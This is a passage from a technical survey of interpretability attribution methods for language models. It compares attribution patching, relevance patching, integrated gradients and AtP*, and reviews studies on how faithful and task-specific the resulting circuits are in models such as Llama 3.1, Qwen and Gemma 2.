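| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 86.87 | 84.39 | 92.92 |
| Qwen3 4B, facts | 104.35 | 41.98 | 71.99 |
| Qwen3 4B, IOI | 54.91 | 32.25 | 82.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, facts | 187.56 | 51.69 | 70.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, IOI | 126.85 | 54.06 | 76.43 |

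LTP beat AtP in all eight rows, but ranking heads by activation did better than LTP in two of the four IOI tests. On GPT-2 Large, which has no gated MLPs, AtP scored higher than LTP on both tasks. The component comparisons include neither AttnLRP nor relevance patching, so they can't show that LTP is better than other LRP methods.

Scores can exceed 100 because keeping only components with high positive scores leaves out those that oppose the answer, which can make the correct token more likely than in the full model. On IOI in Llama 3.1, its probability rose above 140% of the original. A subset that behaves like the full model would stay near 100%, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the subset represents the model more accurately.

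A comparison with activation patching avoids this problem. Jantsch and colleagues patched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 one by one on 200 IOI prompts. The LTP scores identified the important heads well. They had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects, the two lists of the top 20 heads shared 14, and LTP gave the right sign for every head with a real effect. The scores were poor at ordering the remaining heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

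Changing LTP's weights also tests the propagation rules themselves. Giving the values a weight of 1 combines frozen attention with halved gates, the combination missing from the ablation by Achtibat and colleagues:

| Rule, on Llama 3.1 8B | Components, IOI | Words, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 87.74 | 38.26 |
| All attention relevance to the values | 29.14 | 28.37 |
| No gate relevance (all to the other branch) | 45.04 | 26.15 |
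| 90% of gated relevance to the gate | 153.37 | not reported |

Both kinds of freezing did much worse than the default, for components as well as words. This strengthens the case for AttnLRP on Llama-style models, although we still can't tell from this test how much of the benefit comes from including queries and keys and how much from halving the values. Sending most of a gated product's relevance to the gate gave the best result for components. This total is far above 100, so it may partly reflect a better separation of supporting from opposing components.

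LTP's speed advantage depends on the method it is compared with. On long question-answering prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds, with similar memory use. Any method that needs only one backward pass would show a similar gain over activation patching.

### Comparison with an activation of zero

Each of these scores multiplies an activation by a coefficient, which gives a linear estimate of how the output would change if the activation were set to zero. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when inactive, but an attention head rarely outputs zero, so its score also includes what it contributes regardless of the prompt.

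Suppose one head outputs 5 on every prompt, and another outputs 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. If both have a coefficient of 1, they score 5 and 1 on a singular prompt. The first head ranks higher, although only the second carries information about the subject. Averaging over more singular prompts doesn't change this, because the first head always scores 5. Starting from a difference of logits cancels the scores of heads that raise both answers equally, but not the score of a head that raises "is" more whatever the subject. This matters when the scores are used to find circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how specific circuits are to their task.

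Kahardipraja, Hatefi and their colleagues subtract relevance scores on one set of prompts from those on another, which removes some of this shared credit. But coefficients also change from prompt to prompt. If the first head's coefficient is 1 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, its relevance changes by 2.5 even though its output stays at 5. Relevance patching instead subtracts the activations and multiplies the difference by a single set of coefficients, so a head whose output stays the same scores zero.

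## How does relevance patching replace the gradient in attribution patching?

Activation patching measures how the output changes when a component's activation on one prompt replaces its activation on another. Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the patch prompt that supplies the replacement, n(x) is the activation of component n, and L is the score of interest, usually a difference between two logits. Exact measurement takes one forward pass per component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effects of all components from one gradient, and relevance patching (RelP) replaces that gradient with LRP's propagation coefficients.

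### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method as a linear approximation to activation patching:

AtP(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient comes from the original prompt, and the dot product sums over the component's features. If a head's output changes from (1, 2) to (0, 4) and the gradient is (3, 0.5), the estimated effect is (−1 × 3) + (2 × 0.5) = −2.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get every gradient. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that it scores every head at every position about 30,000 times faster than activation patching. Researchers use the scores to choose which components to test with activation patching. This test catches scores that are too high, wasting one forward pass on each, but it misses components whose scores are wrongly near zero.

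Nanda tried AtP on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates agreed well with activation patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights. They also agreed for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, but were poor for the first MLP and the residual stream.

### Why the residual stream and the first MLP fail

Nanda attributes much of the error in attribution patching to LayerNorm. Normalisation keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, so its derivative removes any change along the vector and passes on any change at right angles to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one head's output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, so normalisation has little effect on the gradient's estimate. But replacing the whole stream produces a large change along the old vector, which the gradient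 leaves out.

Patches to the residual stream near the last layer failed because the final LayerNorm still lies between them and the logits. Nanda had expected these patches to work almost perfectly, since little computation remains after them.

For the first MLP, Nanda gives a further reason. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, and its first MLP seems to act as an extension of the embedding. The MLP's output mostly encodes which of about 50,000 tokens is present. A straight line from the vector for "John" to the vector for "Mary" passes through points that correspond to no token, so the slope at one end may be a poor guide to the other.

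As a possible fix, Nanda suggested treating the normalisation factor as a constant. This is reasonable only if the model doesn't use the factor to compute anything important. Kramár and colleagues repeated the suggestion, expecting it to help most with residual-stream patches, but left measuring its effect to later work.

### The formula and the rules

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adopt this repair as one of several LRP rules. RelP keeps the difference in activations and changes only the other factor:

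RelP(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · c(n)

where c(n) is the propagation coefficient of n on the original prompt. In code, c(n) is the gradient of a model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass:

1. Replace the operations that need a rule with versions that freeze or halve the right factors.
2. Run the original prompt, store the activations, and compute L.
3. Run one backward pass from L and store the coefficient of every activation.
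4. Run the patch prompt and store its activations. The two prompts need matching token positions.
5. For each component, subtract the original activation from the patch activation, multiply by the coefficient feature by feature, and add up the products.
6. Average the scores over many prompt pairs.

The paper lists a rule for each kind of layer, but its experiments don't use all of them. The last column shows the choices made in two later studies, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and one by Arora and colleagues, who developed the method in parallel and adopted the name RelP.

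| Layer | Rule listed for RelP | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 | Later studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Freeze the denominator | yes | yes | yes |
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear layer | Epsilon-rule, with or without a stabiliser, or gamma-rule | no stabiliser | no stabiliser | no stabiliser |
| Gated product | Half rule | no gates | yes | yes |
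| Attention | Freeze the attention weights | no | no | yes |

In GPT-2 and Pythia, relevance patching (RelP) differs from attribution patching (AtP) only in freezing the normalisation denominator and applying the identity rule, because the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser is the ordinary gradient. The version tested in 2025 also uses the ordinary gradient for attention, including the extra covariance term that Ali and colleagues derived, so it does not conserve relevance.

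Freezing attention would probably have made the results worse on IOI, because frozen attention weights give a coefficient of zero to any effect that passes through a head's queries. Nanda's edge scores for GPT-2 Small show that some middle-layer heads affect the queries of later heads, and so determine which name the later heads copy.

### What happens to a patch at a normalisation layer

Take RMSNorm on the vector (3, 4) again, with its first output, 0.849, as the metric. The gradient is 0.181 for the first feature and −0.136 for the second. With a frozen denominator, the coefficients are 0.283 and 0. Five patches give these results:

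| Patched vector | True change | AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.697 | −1.086 | −1.697 |
| (−4, 3) | −1.980 | −1.131 | −1.980 |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 1.086 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0.566 | 0.543 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.849 |

RelP is exact in the first three rows, where the patched vector has the same length as the original. The second row resembles a residual-stream patch, because the new vector is at right angles to the old one. AtP should return the new output minus the old one, but here it returns −1.131, which is the new output alone, because the gradient omits the effect of what the patch removed.

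In the last row, the patch doubles the vector. Normalisation removes the doubling, so the true change is zero. AtP correctly gives zero, while RelP gives a change as large as the output itself. Like frozen relevance, RelP also misses the effect of setting the 4 to zero.

In all five rows, RelP exceeds the true change by (s′/s − 1) times the patched output, where s is the old denominator and s′ is the new one. When a patch lengthens the stream by 2%, the error is 2% of the patched output. Freezing the denominator therefore helps when a patch changes the vector's direction a lot but its length very little. Kramár and colleagues expect this for residual-stream patches, since matched prompts tend to give vectors of similar length that can point in quite different directions.

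The effect is smaller when the patch covers a single head. If the stream has a length of 100 and the patch changes it by 5 at right angles, the new length is about 100.12. RelP loses almost no accuracy by freezing the denominator, but the ordinary gradient is nearly as accurate, so RelP can improve on it only slightly.

### Tangents and lines through zero

The identity rule changes the estimate in a similar way. For an activation function, AtP follows the tangent at the original input, while RelP follows the straight line from zero through the original point. GELU, the function in GPT-2, gives:

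| Input before and after the patch | True change | AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −1.113 | −1.085 | −0.977 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.954 | −2.170 | −1.954 |
| −1 to 2 | 2.113 | −0.250 | 0.476 |

The tangent is more accurate than RelP for small changes, because the gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. RelP is less accurate there but exact for a patch that sets the input to zero. In the last row, the neuron is nearly off in the original prompt and on in the patch prompt. Both methods miss most of the effect, but AtP also gets the sign wrong, because GELU slopes downward at −1.

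The half rule has the same trade-off. Suppose a gated unit multiplies 3 by 2. Setting both factors to zero changes the product by −6, which RelP estimates exactly, while AtP estimates −12. Halving both factors changes the product by −4.5, while RelP estimates −3 and AtP estimates −6. If a patch reaches only one factor and sets it to zero, AtP is exact and RelP recovers only half of the change. The half rule therefore suits components that feed both branches of a gated MLP.

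These examples also show that conservation on the original prompt doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for another prompt. In LRP, the products of activation and coefficient sum to the output on the original prompt. RelP multiplies the same coefficients by activations from another prompt, and those products need not sum to the new output. In the doubled-vector example above, the relevance on the original prompt sums exactly to 0.849, but the predicted change is wrong by 0.849.

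### From components to edges

Nanda scores an edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient that reaches the residual stream through the later component alone. RelP uses the same formula with LRP coefficients in place of gradients.

The small model from the previous section, where the embedding contributes 1, a head adds 2 and a ReLU neuron adds −0.5 times their sum, shows the difference from plain relevance. On the patch prompt, suppose the embedding is still 1 and the head outputs 0:

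| Edge | Plain relevance | RelP score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to logit | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding to neuron | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head to logit | 2 | −2 |
| Head to neuron | −1 | 1 |

The embedding's edges score zero because the embedding doesn't change. The scores of the head's two edges sum to −1, which is the true effect of the patch, since the logit falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

Arora and colleagues score edges between individual neurons on a single prompt. They first multiply the source neuron's activation by the derivative of the target neuron's activation with respect to the source's, computed in the modified model. This product measures the source's effect on the target, but the target may matter little to the output. They therefore divide the product by the target's activation and multiply the result by the target's own RelP score. For example, if a source contributes 2 of a target's activation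 of 8, and the target's RelP score is 4, the edge's score is 1.

The backward pass can include or skip the MLPs in between, as it can when we rank components. Including them gives the total effect (−1 for the head in the small model), and skipping them gives the direct effect (−2). Direct effects suit a circuit diagram because the diagram already shows each indirect route as a chain of edges.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. For large components, Nanda computes all pairs with a matrix multiplication. Arora and colleagues first keep the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which still leaves up to 500,000 candidate edges per example.

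### Which prompt supplies the coefficients

*RelP* takes its coefficients from the original prompt and estimates the effect of inserting activations from the patch prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reverses this. It runs the backward pass on the corrupted prompt, in which the key detail is different, and estimates the effect of inserting clean activations:

(n(clean) − n(corrupted)) · c(n) on the corrupted prompt

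Nanda's post also patches in this direction. Reversing the direction flips the sign of the effect and can also change which components are found, because inserting corrupted activations into a clean run finds necessary components, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run finds sufficient ones. Suppose two heads each detect the right name, and either is enough for the answer. Corrupting one head in a clean run changes nothing, since the other still works, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring one has no effect.

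The size of the approximation error also depends on the direction of the patch. In the GELU example, moving from −1 to 2 has a true effect of 2.113, and RelP estimates 0.476. Moving back from 2 to −1 has a true effect of −2.113, but RelP now takes its coefficient from the active neuron and estimates −2.932. RelP therefore underestimates the size of this effect when the backward pass runs on the prompt where the neuron is off, and overestimates it when the pass runs on the other prompt.

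Studies that use the name RelP can thus differ in both the rules and the direction, so their scores aren't interchangeable. The same caution applies to comparisons with other methods. Arora and colleagues point out that a common edge-scoring version of AtP takes its gradient at the original prompt, while the single-step integrated-gradients version takes it at the counterfactual prompt.

### Results on indirect object identification

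Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The original prompts follow templates such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A", where the model has to supply the final name. The patch prompt swaps only the two people's roles. The metric is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the patch prompt's answer. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effects measured by activation patching, where 1 is perfect.

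| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
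| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had a higher correlation than AtP in 23 of the 24 comparisons. AtP did better only on attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where it scored 0.979 and RelP scored 0.962. For attention outputs in the other seven models, RelP's gain was below 0.04 in five, as expected for small changes at right angles to the residual stream. The gain was much larger in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.461 with AtP to 0.965 with RelP.

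The MLP results are relevant to Nanda's explanation for the first MLP. RelP is still a linear estimate, so it should also fail if the main problem were that token embeddings have no meaningful points between them. In GPT-2 Small it reached 0.992 with only the denominators frozen and the identity rule applied to GELU, so those two operations must account for most of AtP's error there. The experiments don't test them separately, so we can't tell how much Nanda's frozen denominator would have helped by itself.

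AtP may have estimated the effects of some MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large accurately despite its correlation of 0.006, because one large error can greatly lower a correlation. Suppose five components have true effects of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and a method estimates 0 for the first and gets the rest right. The correlation is then only 0.13. In the paper's heatmaps for GPT-2 Large, AtP also differs most clearly from activation patching at the first MLP.

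Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effect would still score 1. It is therefore useful for checking which components stand out, but is little help in judging whether RelP predicts the size of an effect in logits.

RelP's weakest results came from the largest model. With the same rules, the correlation for MLP outputs falls from 0.981 in Qwen2-0.5B to 0.622 in Qwen2-7B, and the correlation for the residual stream falls from 0.922 to 0.549. AtP also did badly on the 7-billion-parameter model. One model isn't enough to establish a trend with size, but this result is a reason to check a sample of RelP scores with real patches before trusting them in a large model.

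### Results on subject-verb agreement

A second experiment used RelP to build circuits in Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun separates the subject from the verb. The circuit nodes were SAE features, with individual neurons as a comparison. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the nodes on 300 examples, kept those above a threshold, and tested the resulting circuits on 100 others. They left the first third of the network out of the test because early components often respond to specific words that may not recur in new sentences.

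Circuit faithfulness was measured by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. For example, if the full model scores 4, the model with everything averaged scores 0.5, and the circuit alone scores 3.3, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. A second test averaged the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. If the circuit is complete, the model should lose almost all its performance in this test.

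RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a tenth of the backward passes. RelP did somewhat better for neuron circuits, and for feature circuits without the SAE error terms of the attention and MLP layers. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits by measuring neurons at a different point in the MLP.

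### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients addresses the same weakness that RelP does, but without special rules. For patching, it averages gradients along the path from one prompt's values to the other's, instead of starting from zero. For the patch from (3, 4) to (−3, 4), five steps give −1.681, close to the true −1.697. For the doubled vector, they give the correct 0, which RelP misses. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

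With only a few steps, saturation can still make the estimate wrong. In the two-position attention head with values of 2 and −2, if the first score falls from 10 to 0 while the second stays at 0, the output falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2. AtP estimates −0.002, because the softmax is almost flat at 10. Using five equally spaced points gives an estimate of −1.0 if they include the original score and −3.0 if they include the patched one instead.

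Researchers also disagree on what to interpolate. One version interpolates the token embeddings and lets every later activation follow, while another interpolates the activation under study and leaves the prompt unchanged. Arora and colleagues identify a flaw in the first version, which averages the gradients and then multiplies by the activation's total change. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 3, and rises to 2 in the second half, where its gradient is 1. The rise contributes 2 × 1 = 2, but multiplying the total change by the average gradient gives 2 × 2 = 4. An older variant called conductance avoids this by multiplying each step's gradient by the change in that step.

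### AtP\* and its two corrections

Kramár and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient and corrected two situations in which AtP overlooks important components. They call the combined method AtP\*.

The first correction, the QK fix, handles saturated attention. When a patch changes a query or key, the method recomputes the attention weights exactly and applies the linear estimate only to the steps after that. In the saturated head, the weights change from nearly 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these changes by the values gives −2, the true effect. An efficient implementation does this for all queries and keys with less compute than two extra forward passes.

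The second correction, GradDrop, addresses cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.2. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the total is 0 and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the later layer is blocked, the neuron's score is 1, so the average is above 0. This average helps detect the neuron but doesn't accurately estimate its effect.

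| Method | Passes for each prompt pair | Errors it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 2 forward, 1 backward | – |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Normalisation, activation functions, gates |
| AtP with the QK fix | Fewer than 4 forward, 1 backward | Saturated attention |
| AtP\* | As above, plus 1 backward per layer | Saturated attention, cancellation |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | About m forward and m backward | Any curve along the path, if m is large enough |
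| Activation patching | 1 forward per component | Exact for a single component |

Kramár and colleagues tested their corrections on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. The QK fix found many of the important queries and keys that AtP had missed. GradDrop found a few more important neurons on single prompt pairs but helped less on averages over many pairs, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair, AtP with the QK fix for attention components over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs.

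RelP and the QK fix repair different operations, so neither replaces the other. A researcher could combine them by recomputing the attention weights after a patch and multiplying the changes by LRP coefficients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare RelP with AtP and integrated gradients but not with AtP\*, so how RelP and AtP\* perform relative to each other on the same components remains an open question.

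### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt, share two approximations with RelP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators. For the MLPs, instead of using a rule for the activation function, as RelP does, they train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP outputs with a small number of active features. Error terms add back the difference between the imitated and real outputs on the prompt.

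With these replacements, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. This derivative is computed with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, attention weights and denominators. The weights of the edges into a feature then sum to its input before the activation function. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already built linear graphs from attention outputs and transcoders, using only one forward and one backward pass.

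Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features, and find that the graphs predict the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. They also name frozen attention as a major limitation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but not to the matching "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

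RelP with frozen attention, as in the two later studies, partly shares this blind spot. Because it compares two prompts, it still assigns a score to a head that attends to different positions on the patch prompt. In the two-position head, equal attention would lower the output from 1 to 0, and RelP would multiply that change of −1 by the head's coefficient. But it assigns no score to earlier components for redirecting the head by changing its query.

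## Do circuits found with relevance patching hold up?

A method can estimate the effect of patching single components well and still produce a poor circuit, so researchers also test the circuit as a whole. Two studies from 2026 test whether circuits found with RelP are enough to produce the behaviour and whether they are specific to it.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used four sentence templates, much like those in the RelP experiment on Pythia-70M, and paired each sentence with one whose subject has the other number. For each template they averaged neuron scores over 300 pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs by setting every other MLP neuron to its average activation. Attention heads were not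 candidates for the circuit, so they kept working normally.

A circuit of about 200 neurons found with RelP, counting a neuron separately at each token position, reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Replacing the activations of the circuit's neurons with their average values, while leaving the other neurons intact, removed almost all of the preference.

Earlier neuron circuits were much larger, partly because researchers measured the MLP's output after its last linear map, where single axes have no fixed meaning. When scoring with integrated gradients, measuring the neurons before that map made circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching to RelP then closed the remaining gap to SAE features and required one backward pass instead of ten. However, RelP gave no improvement for SAE features of the residual stream.

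RelP also did better than integrated gradients at choosing edges. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 100,000 edges were enough for over 80% of the behaviour, but that is still far too many edges for a person to read.

To test whether such circuits make sense, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Relevance scores picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in layer 23 turned the answer from the capital into the state for most of 50 similar questions. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by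 hand and picked a multiplier for each group, these results are evidence that the neurons can steer the answer, but not that the model uses only them.

### EAP-IG and circuits of larger components

For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the main alternative to RelP is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges. EAP-IG replaces EAP's single gradient with the average of gradients taken at several steps while blending one prompt's token embeddings into the other's. This average can also score single components.

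For the GELU neuron that a patch turned on in the previous section, RelP estimated a change of 0.476, but the true change was 2.113. If the input moves evenly between the two prompts, five gradients, taken at the start and at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way, give a closer estimate of 1.752. This takes five forward and backward passes.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test suite. The benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the edges between heads and MLP blocks. Every excluded edge is given its activation from the counterfactual prompt. The score is the average distance between circuit faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions, split into an easy and a hard part.

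| Method, on Llama 3.1 | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

They call RelP the best attribution method on this benchmark, but its average only ties that of plain EAP, which uses the ordinary gradient. They also report only the best of several RelP variants. So RelP's clear advantage for neurons disappears for large components in this model.

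### Measuring reuse, necessity and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani test whether a circuit stays the same from prompt to prompt and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

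They scored units with EAP-IG and with RelP, using the replacement rules of Arora and colleagues, which freeze the attention weights. The units were either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

For each prompt, the top 10% of units form that prompt's circuit. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Three measures follow, the last two on 200 separate prompts per task:

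- Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. If three prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, the task circuit is {A} and reuse is 50%.
- Necessity compares setting the task circuit to zero with setting an equally large random set of other units to zero. If accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 70% without the random set and to 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.
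- The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy without its own circuit, minus the average drop without each of the other tasks' circuits. If these drops are 50 and 45 percentage points, the gap is 5 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
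| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With both methods, component circuits recur across prompts, but removing them damages other tasks almost as much as their own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, which raised RelP's specificity gap to 6.9 points for components and 30.7 for neurons.

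### Why component circuits are rarely specific

The 10% cut-off accounts for much of the overlap in the Gemma models. It keeps about 24 of 234 components, and these models have 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% in one Gemma model and 98.5% in the other), so circuits for different tasks could hardly differ. Its circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. Removing one of these circuits removes nearly every MLP block, which damages performance on any task.

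RelP chose more attention heads, which made up 39% to 81% of the circuit in the base Gemma model, depending on the task. The specificity gap under RelP was 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models, but between −1.0 and 1.1 in the two Llama models and Qwen3. The average of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from Gemma, so we can't conclude that RelP generally finds more specific circuits.

Li and Subramani suggest several reasons for the overlap. MLP blocks may do work that every task needs, such as storing facts or turning tokens into a useful representation. A large component can also hold features for many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the start-of-text marker. Models may also reuse the same mechanisms for many tasks, in which case an unspecific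 circuit may be an accurate description.

The necessity scores for components are harder to interpret. The random set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but the circuit often leaves too few. RelP's addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains about 25 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, which leaves about three for the random set. RelP's low necessity of 0.11 could mean that removing its circuits did little harm, or that removing the random sets did almost as much harm. The second reading is plausible because RelP favours later layers, so the random sets contain more early components, which the later layers depend on.

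### Why few neurons recur

The cut-off matters for neurons too. In Llama 3.2 3B, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000 per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for verb agreement in a larger model. If only a few hundred neurons matter for a task, the rest of the 23,000 have small scores, and small differences between prompts determine which of them are included. Reuse counts all included neurons equally, so it can be low even if the most important ones recur every time. Reuse stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only 1% of neurons, but that is still about 2,300 per prompt.

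The neurons that did recur were important. Task circuits typically contained hundreds or thousands of neurons, a small fraction of each prompt's circuit, but their mean necessity under RelP was 0.50.

The two studies also combine prompts differently. Arora and colleagues average the scores and then select neurons, so a neuron with a very high score on a third of the prompts can enter the circuit. Li and Subramani first select neurons for each prompt, and would exclude that neuron because it appears in fewer than half of the prompt circuits. Their prompts also vary more than the verb-agreement templates.

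Neuron circuits were highly specific except on IOI, where removing the circuit didn't change the model's accuracy. A further experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, scored with EAP-IG, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. The neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, which perform much of the computation in IOI.

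Feature circuits in this model were about as specific as neuron circuits but ten times smaller, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons. They were bound to be smaller because the 10% cut-off applied to all 239,616 neurons but only to the 10,700 to 31,100 features with a non-zero score on a prompt. The experiment also did not look for the smallest neuron circuit that works equally well, so the size difference is not good evidence against the claim by Arora and colleagues that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

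### Low agreement between RelP and EAP-IG

The two methods often disagree about which units matter. On the same prompt, their component scores had a mean Spearman rank correlation of only 0.36. The Jaccard overlap between their task circuits (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If the two circuits are the same size, they share about 37% of their components or 28% of their neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

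The rank correlation probably overstates the disagreement, because it gives the order of unimportant components as much weight as the order of important ones. This also lowered LTP's rank correlation with exact patching. Li and Subramani also correlate EAP-IG's scores with the absolute values of RelP's scores. If EAP-IG's scores keep their sign, a component that both methods score at −5 would rank near the bottom for EAP-IG and near the top for RelP.

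### How this fits with RelP's accuracy on IOI

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found correlations above 0.9 between RelP and activation patching for attention and MLP outputs in most of their models. Several differences in design make this compatible with the later results:

| | Original RelP test | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | IOI | Six tasks, including IOI |
| Units | Attention outputs, MLP outputs, residual stream | Single heads, MLP blocks, single neurons |
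| Attention | Ordinary gradient | Frozen weights |
| Score to explain | Difference between two logits | Log-probability of the correct answer |
| Compared with | Activation patching | EAP-IG |

How attention is treated may matter most for IOI, because freezing the attention weights blocks the route through later heads' queries. The high correlations come from a version of RelP that keeps this route open, and mostly from small models. RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the original test.

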